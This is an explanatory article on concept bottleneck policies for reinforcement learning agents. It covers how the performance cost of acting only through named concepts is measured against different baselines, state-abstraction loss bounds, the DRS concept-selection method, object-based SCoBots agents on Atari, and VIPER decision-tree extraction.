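# Performance cost of concept bottleneck policies for reinforcement learning agents

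## What is a concept bottleneck policy, and how is its cost measured?

A concept bottleneck policy is a program that plays a game, steers a robot or handles some other control task by making each decision in two steps. It first turns what it observes into a short list of concepts, which are properties or relations that people can name and verify, such as "the ball is at height 80" or "the door is locked". It then chooses an action using only that list.

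Most modern agents are end-to-end agents, deep neural networks that map raw observations (usually pixels) directly to actions without such a middle step. Even when they perform very well, it is hard to work out from their internal numbers why they went left rather than right. The list of concepts makes an agent easier to inspect, but it can also make the agent perform worse, since anything missing from the list cannot influence the action. How much worse depends a good deal on what one compares the agent with.

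### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. Researchers usually describe the task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

In Pong, for example, an early video game of table tennis, the state is the last few frames on the screen, because a single frame does not show which way the ball is moving. The useful actions are moving the paddle up, moving it down and keeping it still. The reward is +1 when the ball gets past the opponent's paddle, −1 when it gets past the agent's own, and 0 the rest of the time. A game ends when one side has 21 points, so the total reward ranges from −21 to 21.

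A policy, written π, is the rule that maps states to actions, or to probabilities over actions. The agent's total reward over an episode is its return. In theory papers the return is a discounted sum, and the value of a state is the return one expects from there on:

V^π(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s ]

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a common setting, a point won a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point won immediately. Published game scores are normally undiscounted totals.

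Nearly all the studies of concept bottleneck policies train their agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO alternates between collecting experience with the current policy and making several rounds of updates on that experience. It clips the training objective so that an update gains nothing by moving an action's probability far from its old value, for example by more than 20 per cent either way.

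### From X-rays to Pong

The concept bottleneck comes from image classification. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) split a classifier into a function g, which maps an image x to a set of concepts, and a function f, which maps those concepts to the answer, so the prediction is f(g(x)). For knee X-rays, g estimated ten clinical features, such as bone spurs and joint space narrowing, and f computed arthritis severity from those ten numbers. For bird photographs, g estimated 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour, and f chose among 200 species.

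Concept bottlenecks are attractive because a person can correct individual concept values. For example, a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is only an artefact of the image can overwrite that one value, and the predicted grade changes accordingly. This is called test-time intervention, and an ordinary network has no obvious place to do it.

Koh and colleagues found that predicting through concepts did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, where the jointly trained bottleneck had an average error of 0.418, compared with 0.441 for a standard network. On the birds, the standard network got 17.5 per cent wrong and the bottleneck 19.9 per cent, or about 24 per cent when they trained the two functions separately. They described the bottleneck models as comparable to standard ones. That is fair for the X-rays, but on the birds the separately trained bottleneck made over a third more mistakes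 than the standard network. Work on control has used "comparable" just as loosely.

To move the idea to control, put the state where the image was and the action where the label was:

π(s) = f(g(s))

In Pong, g might take the recent frames and output "ball at height 80, moving right; own paddle at height 60", and f would then output "up". The restriction limits the policy when the list of concepts is too short. If the list held only the current positions, f could not use the ball's direction to choose an action, even though the frames show it.

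Control adds two difficulties that a fixed set of photographs does not have. An agent's training data comes from the states it visits, which change as it improves, so a g trained only on a beginner's short rallies may be unreliable in long ones. Labeling is also a much bigger problem, because someone or something has to supply the correct concept values for what can be millions of states.

Concept bottlenecks came to control through multi-agent games. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, 2023) describes work first presented in 2022 on agents that cook together or play capture the flag. At about the same time, *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) applied concept bottlenecks to teams of robots playing tag. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia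 and colleagues, 2024) later applied them to single-agent Atari games. Its "successive concept bottleneck agents", or SCoBots, add relations between objects, such as the distance from paddle to ball. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2025) then reduced the number of labels needed for training. Experts still mostly chose the concepts in advance, as *CausalXRL* (2026) notes of concept methods generally. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) automated that choice.

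### Training the two halves

The most direct way to train such a policy is to train both functions at once, on a single loss:

L = L_RL + λL_C

L_RL is the ordinary loss of the reinforcement learning algorithm, here usually PPO. L_C adds up the errors in the predicted concepts, typically with squared error for a quantity like the ball's height and cross-entropy for a category like "door open". The weight λ sets how much concept accuracy counts in training relative to reward. Grupen kept the concept error out of the reward because including it would have given the agent a reason to avoid any situation whose concepts are hard to predict, whatever the task required.

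The choice of λ matters more than one might guess. Grupen tried values from 0.01 to 10. Up to 0.5, the concept agents matched PPO agents with the same architecture and no concept loss. Above 0.75 the reward fell, and from 5 upwards it collapsed to zero in every environment except the easiest cooking kitchen, because the concept term swamped the signal from the reward. So a concept policy can look expensive merely because somebody set λ too high. (Matching a network of the same shape leaves one question open, namely whether the narrow middle layer hurts both agents equally. On images, at least, Koh and colleagues removed that layer from their standard networks and the errors barely moved.)

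Joint training also has a subtler problem. The function f often receives real-valued outputs from g, such as 0.83 instead of "yes", and the decimals can carry information unrelated to the named concept. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this leakage as a known weakness of the original image models. In a policy, leakage would make the bottleneck seem to reduce performance less than it does, since the action would depend partly on information outside the named concepts. Grupen checked for leakage by replacing every predicted concept with its true value while the agents played. Reward dropped slightly, which suggests some leakage but not much.

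The alternative is to train the two parts separately, by fitting g to labelled examples, freezing it, and then using reinforcement learning to adjust only f. This prevents the reward signal from pushing g to encode other information in the concepts, but f has to act on g's outputs even when they are wrong. Grupen compared the two approaches in one kitchen environment, by blocking the reward signal from reaching g, and they earned about the same reward. Delfosse and colleagues separate the parts completely and apply reinforcement learning only to the choice of action. Ye and colleagues alternate between training g on labels from recent play and freezing it while f learns. They had a practical reason to avoid the joint loss, because joint training used between 1 million and 15 million concept labels per task in their tests.

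### Three meanings of "no loss of performance"

Papers on concept bottleneck policies regularly report that the bottleneck reduces performance little or not at all. These claims are not all equivalent, because the papers compare the concept agent with different baselines.

One baseline is an end-to-end agent, which is the comparison most readers will have in mind. Delfosse and colleagues trained SCoBots and ordinary pixel networks on nine Atari games, using PPO and 20 million frames for both, and described the results as on par. This comparison shows how the score changes when a practitioner switches from the usual kind of agent to the new one, but it does not isolate the effect of the bottleneck, because other things change too. In their main experiments, the SCoBots received object positions from a program that reads the game's memory, while the pixel agents had to learn to interpret the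 images. Similar scores could therefore hide a real loss from the bottleneck, offset by the advantage of near-perfect object positions.

The measured cost also depends on how well the comparison agent performs. On Pong, the pixel agent that Delfosse and colleagues trained scored 16.4 in the newer version of the Atari environment, which randomly repeats the agent's previous action a quarter of the time. In the older version, their pixel agent scored 20.9. SCoBots with some human guidance scored 17.5 in the newer version, which is above 16.4 but below 20.9. Only the comparison with 16.4 is fair, because both scores come from the same version.

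The test procedure can also bias the result. *Prism* (2026) reports no measurable cost for bottlenecked Go agents trained with PPO, and an apparent gain for those trained with DQN, an algorithm that learns a value for each action. The paper attributes that gain to the ordinary DQN agent still making occasional random moves during testing, while the bottlenecked one always played its preferred move.

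A concept agent that wins by a wide margin may have had advantages other than its concept bottleneck. In two-against-two tag, the concept policy of Zabounidis and colleagues won 83 per cent of simulated games, while a baseline without concepts won 19 per cent. A large enough ordinary network could in principle represent the same function from observations to actions, f(g(s)), but the baseline was trained without the expert-designed concept labels. The result shows that this extra supervision can help a great deal, but it is little evidence of how much the restriction reduces performance relative to a baseline that has learned well.

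Ye and colleagues trained a PPO agent on **ground-truth concepts**, the correct values taken from the simulator's internal state, and treated its return as the upper bound, which was 21 in Pong and 86.05 in Boxing. Their claim that LICORICE needs fewer labels "at no cost to performance" is relative to this bound. Because both agents use the same list of concepts, the comparison isolates what an agent loses by having to predict them from images, but it cannot detect problems with the list itself. If Pong's list omitted the ball, both agents would play terribly, yet the one working from images could still reach 100 per cent of the "upper bound".

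This problem occurs in practice in Boxing, where the pixel agents of Delfosse and colleagues scored 90.3 and 99.5, depending on the version of the game. The test conditions differ from those of Ye and colleagues, so the scores are not exactly comparable, but an agent can clearly score higher than 86.05.

Put side by side, the two comparisons split the cost in two. Write R for average return:

R(pixel agent) − R(predicted concepts) = [R(pixel agent) − R(true concepts)] + [R(true concepts) − R(predicted concepts)]

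The main SCoBots experiments measure the first bracket, plus any performance the agents lose when their learned policy is converted into a readable decision tree. LICORICE measures the second bracket. Both can accurately report little or no loss, but neither measures the left-hand side, which is the number someone working from a camera would want. Adding their published results doesn't give that number either, because the concept lists and test conditions differ.

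Comparing a policy's score with **the maximum score of the task** gives the total shortfall, whatever its cause. Raman and colleagues rescale rewards so that 0 is the minimum for each environment and 100 the maximum. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, policies with only two yes-or-no concepts scored at most 38, while three concepts predicted with 95 per cent accuracy allowed a score of 77. Those figures show that the list of concepts and the accuracy of their prediction both matter. They do not show whether an agent working from pixels would have reached 100 or been stuck at 80, so the missing 23 points cannot simply be attributed to the bottleneck.

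An agent that scores 21, the maximum, in every game of Pong has lost no return, whichever agent it is compared with. But tasks easy enough for an agent to reach the maximum are the least likely to reveal a performance cost. Many Atari games have no practical maximum, so researchers may instead use the best score that any agent in the study achieved, as Schulman and colleagues did when they set the best result on each robotics task to 1. On a scale like that, adding an agent that beats the previous best lowers every other agent's score.

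### The human-normalised score

Raw scores are no use for comparing games, since a good result is 20 in Pong and many thousands in Asterix. Atari studies therefore often use the human-normalised score:

human-normalised score = 100 × (agent score − random score) / (human score − random score)

The normalised score sets random play at 0 and the human reference player at 100. In the tables of Delfosse and colleagues, random play in Pong scores −20.7 and the human scores 14.6. The guided SCoBots score 17.5, which normalises to 100 × (17.5 + 20.7) / (14.6 + 20.7), or 108.2. The pixel agent scores 16.4, which normalises to 105.1. The gap of three normalised points is about one point in the game. With three training runs per agent and a spread of one and a half to two points, that gap is too small to show which agent is better.

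Normalised scores can exceed 100, as they do for both Pong agents. A normalised point also represents a different amount of game score in each game. In Boxing, the human reference scores 4.3 and random play 0.1, so each extra punch landed adds about 24 normalised points. In Seaquest, a submarine shooter, one normalised point takes around 200 points of game score. Boxing can therefore affect an average over several games more than all the others combined, so it helps to check each game before concluding that a bottleneck did not reduce performance.

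## Why would acting through named concepts lower the return?

A concept bottleneck policy loses return when two situations have the same concept values but need different actions. The policy behaves the same way in both, so it makes a mistake in at least one. In Pong, for example, if the concepts leave out the ball's direction, a ball approaching the paddle can look identical to one moving away.

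How much this lowers the return depends on the consequences of the mistake and how often the situation comes up. An agent that moves the wrong way while the ball is at the far end of the court usually has time to recover, but one that does so as the ball arrives loses a point.

Theorists studied this problem under the name "state abstraction" long before anyone built a concept bottleneck. State abstraction means treating a group of states as one. A list of concepts does this by grouping all states that have the same description. Raman and colleagues used this connection to derive a limit on the loss in return and a method for choosing concepts.

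### A limit on the loss

The theory uses Q-values, where Q*(s, a) is the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The value of a state, V*(s), is the Q-value of its best action.

To measure how different two states are, Raman and colleagues look for the action on which their Q-values differ most. They call the result the Q-distance:

D(s, s′) = maxₐ |Q*(s, a) − Q*(s′, a)|

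The abstraction error ε of a list of concepts is the largest Q-distance between any two states that share a description:

ε = max D(s, s′), over all pairs with g(s) = g(s′)

As before, g(s) is the description of state s. If V_c is the value of the best policy that sees only those concepts, then in every state

V*(s) − V_c(s) ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²

Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman proved this bound for grouped states in general in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017). Their proof treats each group as a single state whose rewards and transitions are weighted averages of its members'. Averaging over a group changes a Q-value by at most ε. This error recurs at each later step, discounted by γ each time, so the total is at most ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which is ε/(1 − γ).

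The agent then picks the action with the highest distorted value. These values may underestimate the best action by up to ε/(1 − γ) and overestimate the chosen one by as much, so a single choice can lose up to 2ε/(1 − γ) in return. The agent chooses again at every step, so the discounted losses can add up to 2ε/(1 − γ)².

### Four states in a ring

Raman and colleagues illustrate the idea with four states, numbered 1 to 4 and arranged in a ring. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each step it spends in state 1 or 3 and nothing in state 2 or 4. At each step it can stay or move to a neighbouring state. The discount factor is 0.9.

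An agent in an odd-numbered state should stay there, which is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. An agent in an even-numbered state should move to an odd one, which is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The average over the four states is 9.5. The Q-values follow from these:

| | Stay | Move |
|---|---|---|
| States 1 and 3 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 | 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1 |
| States 2 and 4 | 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
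| Difference | 1.9 | 0.1 |

Suppose the only concept is whether the state's number is even. States 1 and 3 then share a description, and so do states 2 and 4. The Q-values are identical within each pair, so ε = 0. The policy "stay if odd, move if even" earns the full 9.5, so using this concept in place of the four states doesn't lower the return.

Now suppose the only concept is whether the number is divisible by 3. State 3 gets its own description, but states 1, 2 and 4 share one. The best action is "stay" in state 1 and "move" in states 2 and 4. The Q-distance between state 1 and the other two is the larger of 1.9 and 0.1, so ε = 1.9.

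The best the agent can do is to stay in state 3 and otherwise keep moving round the ring in one direction:

- State 3 is worth 10.
- State 2 leads straight to state 3, so it is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.
- State 1 earns 1 and leads to state 2, so it is worth 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1.
- State 4 leads to state 1, so it is worth 0.9 × 9.1 = 8.19.

The average is about 9.07, so the bad concept lowers the return by 0.43 on average, or 4.5 per cent, and by at most 0.9, in state 1. The upper bound on the loss is 2 × 1.9 / 0.1² = 380.

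No value in the ring exceeds 10, so an upper bound of 380 on the loss is uninformative. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that, with rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is meaningless once it reaches 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible value. In the ring that happens at ε = 0.05, and with γ = 0.99 at ε = 0.005, so for most practical tasks the formula will not usefully predict the loss.

The bound guarantees that a concept list with ε = 0 loses no return. It also lets us compare lists without training a policy on each, since a smaller ε means a lower maximum loss. But the comparison can mislead, because ε includes differences in value between states even when both need the same action. For example, a Pong rally that is nearly won and one that is nearly lost may both require moving up. Their Q-distance is large, but confusing them at that moment does no harm.

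### Can theory do better?

There is probably no tighter bound that holds for every task. Van Roy (2006), in *Performance Loss Bounds for Approximate Value Iteration with State Aggregation*, studied a closely related bound for methods that store one value per group of states, and constructed tasks in which the loss comes arbitrarily close to that bound.

He also found a much better bound for methods that weight the states in each group by how often the resulting policy visits them. For γ near 1, this removes a factor of 2/(1 − γ), which is 200 when γ = 0.99. However, no known algorithm is guaranteed to find such a solution. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Aggregated States* (2019) gives a learning algorithm whose eventual loss per step is at most proportional to ε. Many earlier bounds also grew with the length of the task.

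The shape of the loss also varies between tasks. Abel and colleagues solved several small problems exactly, merged states whose Q-values lay within ε of each other, and measured the value of the resulting policy as ε grew. In Taxi, where the agent picks up and delivers passengers, the policy kept its full value up to an ε of about 0.025, and then its value collapsed. In a randomly generated problem with 100 states, the value declined smoothly.

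Their explanation is that in Taxi the agent receives a reward only for reaching a goal. If the merged states hide information needed for the delivery, the agent gets no reward, whereas the random problem has many policies that are nearly as good as the best. If the same holds for concept policies, leaving out one concept could be harmless in a task with many near-optimal policies but severely reduce the return in a task with a single goal.

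### Choosing concepts by what they separate

Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS), the algorithm of Raman and colleagues, chooses k concepts from a bank of K candidates. It needs Q-values from an agent trained without concepts, so anyone using DRS has to train an opaque agent before the readable one. The opaque agent doesn't have to be very good, however. In MiniGrid, a grid world with a key and a locked door, 100,000 training steps were enough.

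DRS samples states from that agent's play and computes the Q-distance between pairs of them. A concept separates a pair if it is true in one state and false in the other. The algorithm looks for k concepts that together separate the pairs with the largest Q-distances, starting with the largest. The largest Q-distance among the pairs left unseparated is ε, and no other choice of k concepts can make it smaller. If the estimated Q-values are off by at most δ, the ε of the chosen concepts is at most 4δ above the best possible.

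In the ring with k = 1, the four pairs with a Q-distance of 1.9 are those with one odd and one even state. Evenness separates all four, while divisibility by 3 separates only the two that include state 3, so DRS would choose evenness.

DRS can also require the list to separate a given share of the pairs whose best actions differ, which partly makes up for ε ignoring actions. Raman and colleagues set this share at 75 per cent in their experiments. They also dropped the rule of working strictly down from the largest distance because it hurt results in CartPole. The proof of the smallest possible ε therefore applies to a stricter algorithm than the one they tested.

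Finding the list of concepts with the highest return is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case efficiently. The proof builds a task out of pairs of states. In one state of pair i, "left" earns a reward wᵢ, and in the other "right" does. The agent always earns wᵢ if a chosen concept separates the pair; otherwise it has to guess, and averages wᵢ/2. Picking the best k concepts is then the same as picking k sets that cover the most valuable collection of items, a standard problem known to be NP-hard. The result holds even when the concepts are perfectly accurate and the Q-values are known.

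This has not been much of an obstacle so far. For Pong, DRS took under ten minutes to choose 57 of 228 candidates, even though there are more than 10⁵⁴ ways to do so.

Errors in the concepts are harder to deal with. Raman and colleagues prove that if every concept predictor makes even a few mistakes, an adversary who chooses where they fall can make ε as large as possible. The adversary takes the two states with the largest Q-distance and, in one of them, flips every concept on which they differ. Each affected predictor is then wrong in only one state, so the guarantee would be lost even if there were a million states and the predictor's accuracy were 99.9999 per cent.

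The bound on the loss in return depends on the worst pair of states, however rare. The actual loss may well be small, since confusing one state in a million with another has little effect unless the agent often passes through that state.

Raman and colleagues offer a variant called DRS-log for errors that are random and independent. If two states differ on a concept, a predictor with accuracy p gives them different labels with probability p² + (1 − p)², because two wrong answers also differ. This probability is about 0.9 at 95 per cent accuracy and about 0.75 at 85 per cent. If the states differ on two concepts, each predicted with 85 per cent accuracy, at least one concept's labels will differ about 94 per cent of the time. DRS-log may therefore choose overlapping concepts that would be redundant if the predictions were perfect.

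### Results in five tasks

Raman and colleagues tested DRS in CartPole, MiniGrid, Pong, Boxing and a simulator of type 1 diabetes, in which the agent chooses insulin doses to control blood glucose. All the concepts were yes-or-no statements, and most compared a measurement with a threshold, such as "paddle height above 0". They trained every policy with PPO, six times per setting. Each policy could use a quarter of the candidate concepts (k = K/4), which was 3 of 12 in CartPole and 11 of 44 in MiniGrid.

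They compared DRS with three simpler ways of choosing. One picked concepts at random. Another, "variance", picked those that switch most evenly between true and false. The third, "greedy", picked those that best accounted for differences in Q-values. With perfectly accurate concepts, the results were as follows:

| Task | Raw reward rescaled to 0–100 | DRS compared with the best alternative |
|---|---|---|
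| CartPole | 0 to 500 | 159% higher |
| MiniGrid | 0 to 1 | 28% higher |
| Pong | −21 to 21 | lower |
| Boxing | 0 to 100 | 5% higher |
| Glucose | −20 to 40 | 44% higher |

When neural networks predicted the concepts from images, DRS and DRS-log beat the alternatives by at least 58 per cent in CartPole and were at or near the top in MiniGrid, Pong and Boxing. DRS also did best when the experimenters corrected some concept values during play.

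These gains are measured against other concept policies, not an end-to-end agent. They show that a poorly chosen list of concepts can greatly reduce return. The percentages also depend on where each scale starts. In Pong, improving from −11 to −1 doubles the rescaled score, though the agent still loses. Raman and colleagues set the ends of the glucose scale from the performance of the policies in their own study, so 100 is not a theoretical maximum.

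DRS's choices in MiniGrid suggest why it helps. It consistently chose concepts for the direction the agent was facing, which the variance and greedy methods both left out. Without that information, an agent cannot determine whether to turn or walk forward.

The Go agents in *Prism* show something similar, although their concepts have numbers instead of names. The most common concept was active in 33 per cent of positions, and replacing the agent's moves there with random ones lowered its win rate by 9.4 percentage points. Doing the same for a concept active in 15.4 per cent of positions lowered it by 48.2 points, so how often a concept applies is evidently a poor guide to how much the agent needs it.

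Both the number of concepts and their accuracy limited the return. CartPole gives a point for each step the pole stays up. With two concepts, the score was capped at 38, or 190 of 500 steps, and with three accurate concepts it was 77, or 385 steps. When the predictors were only 85 per cent accurate, the score was capped at 43. Accuracy of 95 per cent was enough for a score of 93 in MiniGrid, but not for a near-optimal result in Pong or the glucose task.

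In MiniGrid, more accurate concepts mainly made the agent learn faster, while adding concepts improved its final performance. The theory predicts the second effect, because more training cannot help the agent distinguish two states with identical concept values. The CartPole training curves were much noisier.

The results with predicted concepts are harder to interpret because Raman and colleagues passed the predictors' raw scores to the policy instead of rounding them to yes or no, and raw scores leave room for leakage. Leakage may have made some short lists of concepts look more sufficient than they are. It might also help explain why DRS did badly in Pong with perfect concepts but well with predicted ones, though Raman and colleagues say only that the chosen concepts made better use of uncertainty.

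### Why a short list can also help

The bound compares the best possible policy with the best policy that sees only concepts. On that comparison a bottleneck can never come out ahead. But agents learn from limited experience, and they often fall short of the best policy open to them. For a trained concept agent, the total shortfall has two parts:

V* − V_learned = [V* − V_c] + [V_c − V_learned]

The first bracket is the return lost because the concepts leave out information, and the second is the return lost because the agent failed to learn the best policy available to it. A large enough end-to-end network loses little or nothing in the first bracket but may lose far more in the second. With three perfectly accurate yes-or-no concepts, a CartPole policy has to choose left or right in at most eight cases, while an agent working from pixels must first learn to find the pole.

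*Abstraction Selection in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kulesza and Singh, 2015) describes the same trade-off for grouped states. Finer groups distort the task less, but each one gets less data, so the agent's estimates are noisier. *Performance-Driven Environment Abstraction with Multi-Timescale Learning* (2026) addresses this trade-off by splitting or merging groups during learning to reduce the estimated loss.

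The amount of training can therefore change which agent earns the higher return. With little experience, a concept agent may beat an end-to-end agent because it has less to learn. With much more experience, the end-to-end agent can catch up, while the concept agent still lacks any information its list of concepts leaves out. A comparison after a short training run could thus understate the eventual loss in return.

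There is good evidence that a narrow bottleneck need not hurt an agent's performance. In *Learning in Low-Dimensional Subspaces*, Todorov and Sabatelli (2026) compressed the internal features of ordinary agents, 256 or 512 numbers in the larger tasks, into just a few. Two numbers were enough to match the uncompressed agent in classic control tasks, but one was not. Between one and three were enough in miniature versions of Atari games. Five full Atari games and four simulated robotics tasks needed more, but performance recovered in every case once the bottleneck passed a modest size, and in one robotics task the compressed agent did slightly better than the original.

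The comparison with CartPole's two concepts is not quite fair, because a real number can carry far more information than a yes or no. More importantly, these networks could learn what to send through the channel, and Todorov and Sabatelli found that the resulting numbers did not correspond to anything meaningful in the task. A concept bottleneck has to use its few channels for concepts that people have named, whether or not those are what the agent needs.

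## How does an Atari agent act only through objects and relations?

SCoBots, the Atari agents of Delfosse and colleagues, choose each action in three stages. The first turns the screen into a list of objects, such as a ball and two paddles. The second computes relations between the objects, such as how far the paddle is below the ball. The third picks an action from the result. In the earlier notation, the concept function g now has two parts, so the policy becomes

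π(s) = f(r(o(s)))

where o finds the objects, r computes the relations and f chooses the action. The agents are "successive" concept bottlenecks because o and r form two bottlenecks in a row. The bird classifier described earlier needed only the first kind, since a wing's colour helps to identify a bird all by itself. In Pong, the ball's height is not much use until one compares it with the paddle's.

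### From the screen to objects

An Atari screen is 210 pixels high and 160 wide, with three colour values per pixel, according to the documentation of Gymnasium, the software library that provides the games. That makes 100,800 numbers per frame. SCoBots replace them with a short record for each object:

- its class, such as "ball" or "player"
- its x and y coordinates, now and at the previous step
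- its width and height
- its most common colour, as red, green and blue values
- its orientation, if it has one, such as the direction a skier is facing

In the main experiments, o is the memory-reading program mentioned earlier, which Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023) describe in *OCAtari*. In principle, o could instead be a neural network that detects objects in the image.

The Atari 2600 had only 128 bytes of working memory in which a game could keep track of everything that moved. OCAtari converts those bytes into object records. This requires working out what each byte means, because the bytes are unlabeled and every game uses its own encoding. Kangaroo, for example, stores the player's height partly as a category instead of a number of pixels.

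To find the encodings, the OCAtari team had people and computer agents play each game while a second program located the objects on the screen by their colours. The team looked for bytes that changed along with an object's position. They could also change a byte and see what moved.

They then checked the memory readings against the colour-based program, counting an object as correct if the two methods placed its centre within 5 pixels of each other. With a trained agent playing Pong, the readings scored 96.5 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and spurious objects. Some of the remaining disagreements aren't really errors, because Atari objects often blink or overlap, and the memory still holds their positions when the screen doesn't show them.

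Delfosse and colleagues call the extractor "quasi-perfect", which seems fair. When an object is hidden, the extractor gives SCoBots information that even perfect vision could not get from the current frame.

### From objects to relations

The second stage applies a fixed set of functions to the objects and involves no learning. The frame of Pong below is invented, but its sizes and speeds are based on JAXAtari, a reimplementation of Atari games. The agent controls the right-hand paddle. The y coordinate is measured downwards from the top of the screen, so a larger y is lower.

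| Object | Position now (x, y) | Previous position | Size in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | (100, 88) | (90, 98) | 2 × 4 |
| Agent's paddle | (140, 112) | (140, 112) | 4 × 16 |
| Opponent's paddle | (16, 94) | (16, 104) | 4 × 16 |

The ball is travelling up and to the right, towards the agent's paddle, which is too low to meet it. Applied to the ball and that paddle, the relation functions give these values:

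| Relation | What it computes | Value in this frame |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | The signed gap along each axis | 40 across, 24 down |
| Euclidean distance | The straight-line distance | 46.6 |
| Velocity | The change in position since the last step | Ball: (10, −10) |
| Speed | The size of that change, without its direction | Ball: 14.1 |
| Trajectory | The point on one object's path nearest to another object | x = 108 |
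| Centre | The midpoint between two objects | (120, 100) |
| Colour | The closest named colour | Ball: white |

Another function keeps only the few objects closest to the player. The set can also include a function that passes a property on unchanged, so the agent can still use, say, the paddle's own height.

People choose all these functions. Delfosse and colleagues suggest starting with general ones, such as distance and speed, and adding others as a game requires. On their conference poster, they add that a large language model could also supply the functions. In their experiments, they chose the functions themselves, and for the "guided" SCoBots they also removed whatever they considered unnecessary for each game.

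For the guided agents, the researchers kept distance along each axis in eight of the nine games and velocity in four. They kept speed in Freeway and Tennis, trajectory only in Tennis, and centre only in Skiing. No guided agent used Euclidean distance or colour. The lists reflect the researchers' judgement of what matters in each game, so they don't show which relations would have been most useful to an agent.

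### From relations to an action

The last stage is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. Each test compares one number with a threshold. Suppose the tree uses the vertical distance from ball to player, meaning the paddle's y minus the ball's y, which is 24 in this frame. The agent might then reach its action as follows:

1. Is the vertical distance greater than −3? It is 24, so yes.
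2. Is the ball's horizontal velocity greater than 0? It is 10, so yes.
3. Is the vertical distance greater than 14? Yes, so move up.

In words, the ball is coming and the paddle is well below it, so the paddle should go up. At the next step the agent reads the new positions, recomputes the relations and goes through the tree again.

This path is invented, but real ones look similar. A Pong tree on the poster also tests whether the vertical distance from ball to player exceeds −3, the value at which the ball is roughly level with the top of the paddle. Other tests compare the same distance with 58, 63 and 72, or check whether the paddle's y is at most 116.

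A person can follow such a path, which may contain only a handful of tests, and see exactly which numbers led to the action. It is harder to see why the threshold is 63 and not 50, or whether the full tree, with its hundreds of tests, produces sensible play.

### Why train a neural network first?

Decision trees are easy to read but hard to train by trial and error. PPO improves a policy through many small adjustments to its weights. A tree is difficult to improve this way because changing a threshold slightly usually changes no actions, while testing a different property can change many at once.

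*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) compared the two ways of training a decision tree on CartPole. An algorithm that repeatedly retrained a tree during reinforcement learning scored 104.3 out of 200 after 200,000 games. A tree containing a single test, trained to copy a trained neural network, scored the full 200.

SCoBots therefore begin with a small neural network, which PPO trains on the relations. It has two layers of 64 ReLUs, units that output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. The network's inputs all have names, but even with about ten inputs it has around 5,000 weights, and nobody can work out the strategy by reading them.

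Delfosse and colleagues justify the switch to a tree by citing Çağlar Aytekin's proof that every ReLU network is equivalent to some decision tree. But the exact equivalent would not help a reader much, because its tests would involve weighted sums of many concepts and it could have an enormous number of branches. SCoBots use a smaller tree that approximates the network, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the tree plays equally well.

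### How VIPER copies the network

The copying algorithm is VIPER, which Bastani and colleagues introduced. A tree fitted only to recordings of the network's play will make some mistakes, and these can lead to positions the network never reached. In Pong, a good network rarely leaves its paddle at the wrong end of the court, so its games contain few examples of how to recover.

VIPER gets round this by letting the tree play too:

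1. The trained network plays several games, and VIPER records each state and the network's action.
2. A standard algorithm fits a decision tree to these examples.
3. The tree plays, and the network supplies the action it would have taken in each state the tree visits.
4. VIPER adds the new examples to the old ones and fits another tree.
5. After many rounds, VIPER keeps the tree that performed best.

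An older algorithm called DAgger already worked in roughly this way. VIPER adds a rule about which examples matter. Before fitting each tree, it resamples the examples, so that states with a larger weight appear more often:

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

V(s) is the value of the state when the network plays, and minₐ Q(s, a) is the value of taking the worst action first and then letting the network play. When the ball is about to reach the paddle, the worst action loses a point, so the weight is large. When the ball has just left for the other end, every action is worth about the same, so the weight is small and a mistake by the tree matters little.

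PPO does not learn Q-values, so for networks like those in SCoBots, Bastani and colleagues substitute the logarithm of the probability that the network gives each action. Suppose it gives "up" a probability of 0.98 and its least likely action 0.005. The weight is then log(0.98/0.005), or about 5.3. If the highest and lowest probabilities are 0.4 and 0.25, the weight is about 0.5, so the first state appears about 11 times as often as the second. This method treats the network's confidence as a measure of how much the choice of action matters, but a network may give one action a much higher probability than the others even when the choice makes no difference.

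The weights make the trees much smaller. These are the smallest trees with which the two algorithms reached a given score in Pong, counting both tests and final actions as nodes:

| Pong score | VIPER | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 nodes | 127 nodes |
| 20 | 127 nodes | 3,459 nodes |
| 21 | 769 nodes | 7,967 nodes |

Raising the score from 20 to a perfect 21 took six times as many nodes. A tree of 769 nodes has 384 tests, so a reader who wants to understand the whole policy might well prefer to give up the last point. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees are not the best available for their size, so part of this trade-off may come from the algorithm rather than from trees themselves.

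The Pong tree learned from a network that took pixels as input. The tree received only a few numbers that Bastani and colleagues had extracted from the images to describe the ball and the agent's own paddle. The network and the tree both averaged 21 over 50 games, so replacing a pixel network with a concept-based tree did not reduce performance here.

In HalfCheetah, a harder task in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to run, the network scored 4,189 and its tree scored 4,014, about 4 per cent less, even though the tree had 9,757 nodes. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes more generally that a tree that cannot approximate its teacher well produces a poor policy.

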